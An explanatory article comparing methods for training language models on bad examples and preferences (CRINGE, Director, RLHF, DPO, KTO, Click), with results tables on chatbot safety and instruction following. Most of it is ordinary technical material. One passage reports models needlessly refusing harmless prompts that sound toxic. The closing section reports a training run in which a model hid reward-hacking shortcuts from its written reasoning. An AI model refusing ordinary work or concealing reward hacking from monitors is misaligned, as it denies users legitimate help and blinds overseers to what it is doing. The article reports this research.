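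They then tested several kinds of safety training on top of the good/bad labels. The prompts came from real conversations, which the researchers had sorted into four levels of hostility. Every version gave at least 97.8% safe replies at the friendliest level, so the table shows only results for the most hostile level.

| Training examples | Safe in the most hostile chats | Reward-model score | Generation F1 |
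|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 64.2% | 83.3% | 0.165 |
| Good/bad labels | 59.8% | 90.4% | 0.175 |
| Labels, plus unsafe replies as negative examples | 64.8% | 71.3% | 0.123 |
| Labels, plus one canned safe reply | 99.4% | 39.7% | 0.138 |
| Labels, plus varied safe replies | 99.4% | 87.7% | 0.156 |
| Labels, plus varied safe replies, penalized in harmless chats | 99.6% | 90.4% | 0.172 |
| As above, plus unsafe replies as negative examples | 99.8% | 88.8% | 0.174 |

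The third row is the most direct test of whether training on unsafe replies as negative examples can make a chatbot safe. The training failed to do this, as safety ended up only 0.6 points above the original model's. The reward-model score also dropped by 19 points because the chatbot often wrote incoherent messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had too few examples of good replies on sensitive subjects, since the CRINGE loss specifies only "what not to say".

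They offer this as a likely explanation and did not test it separately, but it fits how the loss works. The loss contrasts each bad token with one of the model's own top five tokens. If the model has no good answer to abuse, all five may be poor, and training then makes one poor token more likely and another less likely. The original CRINGE experiments were less exposed to this problem because their safety data included acceptable messages as well as toxic ones, and the second round added the chatbot's own safe replies as good examples.

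In the fourth row, the researchers gave the chatbot something safe to say by replacing each unsafe reply in the training data with "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" Safety rose to 99.4%, but the chatbot also changed the subject in harmless conversations, and its reward-model score fell to 39.7%. The 2020 work on changing the subject had the same problem. Varying the wording and naming a topic from the user's last message brought the score back to 87.7%.

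The CRINGE loss could fix the remaining overuse of the canned reply. The researchers added harmless conversations with the canned reply as a negative example, and kept it as a positive example in unsafe ones. The reward-model score returned to 90.4%, and safety stayed above 99%. The model already has plenty of sensible replies in a harmless conversation, so when training makes the canned one less likely, a good alternative can replace it.

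Once the chatbot had a safe reply to use, adding unsafe replies as negative examples raised safety by only 0.2 points and lowered the reward-model score by 1.6. The classifier that found the unsafe training examples also graded this test, so the 0.2-point gain means little. The jump in safety from about 60% to 99% is far too large to dismiss, although a canned change of subject is easy for a classifier to rate as safe.

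### When bad examples alone are enough

Training only on bad examples has worked well in mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt 7,500 problems and trained it only by penalizing its wrong solutions. The share of test problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses both correct and wrong solutions, reached 76.6%.

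The difference probably lies in what each model could already do. Before this training, the model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once when given 256 attempts at each, so a correct solution was nearly always available to replace a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalties refine existing knowledge and do not teach new behavior. If Xu and colleagues' explanation is right, the small BlenderBot 3 had no comparable supply of good replies to abusive messages.

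Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied unlearning that used penalties without good examples. They found that steps throughout training consistently moved the model toward the replies it gave at the end. Penalties alone can therefore lead to a stable result, but not one the developer chooses.

Overuse of safe replies is still a problem in 2026. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models refused more than 90% of toxic test prompts, but refusal rates also passed 20% on harmless prompts that sound toxic, such as "How to kill a python process", a routine computing question. The researchers found that the models process the two kinds of prompt similarly, so training on one affects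 the other.

They first train the model to distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones that look similar, and then teach it to refuse. They report that this reduces needless refusals with little loss of safety. Xu and colleagues had penalized the safe reply in harmless chats, but they did not report results for harmless prompts that look toxic, which are the harder case.

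## How do the two methods compare with RLHF and its successors?

Director and the CRINGE loss learn from binary feedback (good/bad labels). Pairwise preferences, where a person picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, had become more popular by the end of 2023, according to *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The best-known method that uses pairwise preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

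### How RLHF works

RLHF first trains a reward model on preference data to give each reply a score, r. The loss for a pair of replies is −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is the sigmoid. If the better reply scores 2 and the worse one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, it is 1.31. The CRINGE loss uses the same formula, but with the logits of two tokens instead of the scores of two replies.

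The language model then writes replies to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The usual training method is PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, which means it makes a reply's tokens more likely if the reply scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each token. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%, PPO stops pushing it further until the model has written new replies.

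Reward models make mistakes, and long training against one can produce strange text that scores well. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty of β × ln(P ÷ P_start) from the score, where P is the reply's probability under the current model and P_start is its probability under the starting model. With β = 0.1, a reply that has become 20 times more likely loses 0.3 points.

The score and the penalty together have an exact best solution:

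P(reply) = P_start(reply) × e^(r/β) ÷ Z

Director's decoding rule has the same form, with ln P_class as the score and γ in place of 1/β. Director applies the rule to each token as it generates a reply, whereas RLHF trains a model to approximate the rule for whole replies. RLHF adds no computation during generation, but PPO training typically involves four models: the model being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value function.

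### DPO and KTO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranging the equation above gives the score as β ln(P ÷ P_start) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. This term cancels in the difference between two scores, so the rest can go straight into the reward model's loss:

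L_DPO = −ln σ(β × [ln(P_better ÷ P_better,start) − ln(P_worse ÷ P_worse,start)])

Reducing this loss lowers ln P for the worse reply, as the reversed loss does. The reversed loss ruins a model when nothing limits it, but in DPO the sigmoid limits the push on each pair as the bracket grows. With β = 0.1, the relative strength of the push is 0.5 at the start, when the bracket is 0, and falls to 0.12 when the bracket reaches 20 and to 0.007 when it reaches 50.

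KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a 2024 method, returns to binary feedback within this framework. It also uses ln(P ÷ P_start) as the score, but compares it with the model's average drift from its starting point instead of with a second reply. Training moves the scores of good replies above that average and those of bad replies below it. The effect is strongest near the average and fades in both directions, so a "bad" reply that the model still strongly favors has little influence on training. This could be useful when labels are as unreliable as those from BlenderBot 3's users.

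| Method | Labels | Signal falls on | Trains on the model's new replies | Extra cost when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Good/bad | Each token | No | A second output layer |
| CRINGE | Good/bad | Each token | From the second round | None |
| RLHF with PPO | Pairwise | Whole reply, shared out by the value function | Throughout | None |
| DPO | Pairwise | Whole reply | Not in the standard form | None |
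| KTO | Good/bad | Whole reply | Not in the standard form | None |

### Iterative CRINGE is already close to RLHF

From its second round on, CRINGE follows the same loop as RLHF, with a classifier judging the chatbot's new replies. Xu and colleagues write that this classifier can be "seen as a reward model", and the BlenderBot 3x team called theirs one. CRINGE and RLHF also treat good replies similarly, since rewarding a model's correct answers, as Zhu and colleagues note, resembles ordinary supervised training on them.

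CRINGE differs from RLHF mainly in how it trains on bad replies, replacing the policy-gradient step with its contrast between tokens. It also reduces the classifier's judgment to good or bad, so a dull reply can count the same as an abusive one. It collects new replies in one large batch per round, while PPO keeps collecting them as the model changes. It has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, although continued training on good text probably limits the drift somewhat.

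### Pairwise CRINGE

Xu and colleagues adapted the CRINGE loss to pairwise preferences in December 2023. They define the margin between two replies as

M = ln P(better) − ln P(worse)

and multiply the whole CRINGE objective, including the ordinary loss on the better reply, by a gate:

g = σ((b − M) ÷ τ)

The setting b determines how large the margin must be before the gate closes, and τ determines how gradually it closes. With b = 0 and τ = 10, the gate is 0.88 when the worse reply is ahead by 20, 0.5 when the two are level, 0.12 when the better reply is ahead by 20, and 0.007 when it is ahead by 50. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. The last three values match those for DPO with β = 0.1, because 1/τ has the same role as β. Unlike DPO, Pairwise CRINGE measures the margin without reference to the starting model, so it doesn't need a frozen copy of it.

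Besides changing individual tokens, training can reduce the loss by widening the margin, which closes the gate. This signal depends on the probabilities of whole replies, as in DPO.

Xu and colleagues first tested Pairwise CRINGE on reducing repetition in GPT-2 Medium. They used 49,285 pairs of texts, and only the worse text in each pair was guaranteed to contain a repeated three-token sequence. Before this training, the model produced about 15 such repeats per continuation, compared with 0.9 in human text. Training with either DPO or Pairwise CRINGE brought it close to the human figure, and plain CRINGE left slightly more repeats.

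### The AlpacaFarm results

The larger test used AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for methods that train a model to follow instructions. Every method started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. The researchers then trained it on human preferences between pairs of replies to another 10,000 instructions. For plain CRINGE, they labeled the better reply in each pair good and the worse one bad.

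In the second round, the model wrote four replies to each of 20,000 new instructions, and AlpacaFarm's reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. For the evaluation, a language model compared each system's replies to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's Davinci-003. All results except the starting model's are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Rounds | Win rate against Davinci-003 |
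|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 36.7% |
| Plain CRINGE | 1 | 45.9% |
| Plain CRINGE | 2 | 47.7% |
| PPO | – | 48.5% |
| DPO | 1 | 50.2% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 1 | 52.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 2 | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 2 | 54.7% |

Plain CRINGE did worse than both PPO and DPO, even with a second round of training. It also trailed them by 1.2 points after one round on preferences from language models. One likely reason is that converting preferences to binary labels marks the worse of two replies as bad, so CRINGE trains against it even when it is decent.

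Pairwise CRINGE had the highest win rate, but its lead over iterative DPO was only 1.1 points. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 805), or about 1.8 points. Averaging over three seeds does not remove this error, because every run uses the same prompts. The shared prompts also make comparisons between methods somewhat more precise than this figure implies, but a 1.1-point lead is still too small to rank them.

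Much of Pairwise CRINGE's lead over ordinary DPO comes from iteration. It finished 4.5 points ahead of single-round DPO, and 2.7 of those points came from its second round. DPO gained more from a second round, 3.4 points. Pairwise CRINGE beat PPO by 6.2 points, even though PPO also had the reward model and the extra instructions. But the AlpacaFarm team trained that PPO model, so Xu and colleagues, who only evaluated it, may have tuned their own method more carefully.

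Most of Pairwise CRINGE's first-round gain over plain CRINGE came from its gradual gate. With a hard gate, which is either fully open or fully closed, the first-round win rate was 47.8%, only 1.9 points above plain CRINGE. The gradual gate added another 4.2 points. Xu and colleagues suspect that it helps because it lets through a training signal that a hard gate blocks. If they are right, most of the gain comes from a signal about whole replies, and less from the original token-by-token contrast.

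The bad replies also had a very small weight, α, in the token loss. The best values of α were 0.005 to 0.01, compared with 0.5 to 5 in the original CRINGE experiments. Xu and colleagues do not report a model trained only on the preferred replies, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the token contrast contributed.

### An outside test of Director and CRINGE

In *CLICK*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2023) tested both methods on harder conversations. They used the small BlenderBot model from the original experiments and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of chats in which people deliberately provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies. About 76% of the bot replies in the training set are toxic.

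Their own method, Click, has the chatbot write 20 replies to each training prompt and a classifier label them. It pairs each toxic reply with a safe one, preferably the likeliest of those less probable than the toxic reply. The loss for a pair is

max(0, 20 + ln P(toxic) − ln P(safe))

This falls to zero once the safe reply's log-probability is 20 higher, making it about 500 million times more likely. The model also continues its ordinary training on safe replies.

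Each chatbot wrote 25 replies to every prompt. In the table, toxicity is the average chance that a classifier flagged at least one of the 25 replies to a prompt. Perplexity measures how improbable the replies are under a larger BlenderBot, so a lower number suggests more fluent text. Variety is the number of distinct two-token sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
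|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.453 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| CRINGE | 0.437 | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.93 | 0.26 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| Click, second round | 0.056 | 7.71 | 0.47 |

CRINGE did barely better than training on the safe replies and ignoring the toxic ones, and its text was the least fluent. In one example, when a person asked whether it liked people of all races, the CRINGE model replied that it did, then added, "I'm a big fan of the police brutalities".

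The toxicity measure is strict. If every reply had the same independent chance of being toxic, CRINGE's score would mean about one toxic reply in 44. The true rate is probably higher, because toxic replies tend to cluster on certain prompts.

Director was much safer than CRINGE, but its replies were much less varied. The low variety probably improved its toxicity score, since a chatbot that gives nearly the same reply 25 times has fewer chances to produce a toxic one. The decoding settings also favored safety over quality, since Zheng and colleagues used a weight γ of 10, twice the value in the original safety test.

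CRINGE may have had the opposite problem. Zheng and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.3, all below the original range, although the middle value did best. Their appendix doesn't list the number of rounds they ran for CRINGE. If they ran only one, CRINGE never trained on the chatbot's own replies, while Click did from the start.

Zheng and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they used the same classifier to label Click's training examples and to score the test. The classifier agreed with human labels only 82% of the time. But people who compared replies to 100 prompts also found Click less toxic than its rivals and about as fluent. The test is therefore good evidence that CRINGE can fail on adversarial conversations, but weaker evidence of how far CRINGE at its best would trail Click.

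Zheng and colleagues argue that a loss on whole replies lets training concentrate on the tokens that make a reply toxic. The mathematics supports this, because the slope of ln P(reply) with respect to a token's logit is 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.9, perhaps one that grammar requires, therefore gets a push of only 0.1. CRINGE pushes such a token down with a strength of at least 0.9, even if it is harmless.

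### Learning from wrong answers

Binary labels became common again with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming. A program checks each answer and gives it +1 or −1, so training doesn't need a reward model. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, has the model answer each problem several times, then subtracts the mean of those rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58.

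Zhu and colleagues compared training on wrong answers alone, on correct answers alone, and on a weighted mix of both. The table gives the share of test problems their model solved in one attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training signal | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
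| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training on correct answers alone made the model more accurate but less varied, so it could no longer solve some problems it had sometimes solved before. Penalizing wrong answers kept the variety. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the penalty's effect on a token in a wrong answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the effect is again small for tokens the model is nearly sure of. Because the wrong answers come from the model itself, the penalty stops once the model no longer makes mistakes.

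Zhu and colleagues got their best balance by giving wrong answers ten times the weight of correct ones, while Xu and colleagues gave the token loss on bad replies a weight of 0.01 or less. The losses differ too much to compare these weights directly. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with PPO and GRPO but not with CRINGE. They also note that recent work on reasoning often makes the penalty for drifting from the original model very small or drops it, so CRINGE's lack of one is no longer unusual.

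The choice of wrong answers also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors. The paper trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, for use as negative examples.

### When the good reply becomes less likely too

Pairwise training can go wrong when the rejected reply is a near miss. DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two replies, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on one prompt at a time to prefer "No" to "Never". The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

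The rows of weights in the output layer explain how this can happen. Training moves the hidden state toward the row for "No" and away from the row for "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so their rows have much in common. The common part cancels, and the remainder can point toward an unrelated or opposite word.

The same effect can make a chatbot less safe. When Razin and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts through preference training, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs whose two replies produced similar hidden states contributed most to the drop. Removing those pairs prevented it, and worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred reply.

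CRINGE moves the hidden state in the same way, toward the row for the alternative token and away from the row for the bad one. It could therefore displace probability too, although its training on good replies should offset some of this. Click deliberately pairs replies of similar probability, but Razin and colleagues measured a different kind of similarity.

### Penalizing what a model writes about its own work

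An insult is harmful because of its words, so a chatbot that stops writing insults has stopped doing that harm. But a model's written reasoning is partly a record of what the model is doing, so training can change the reasoning without changing the behavior.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with such shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.
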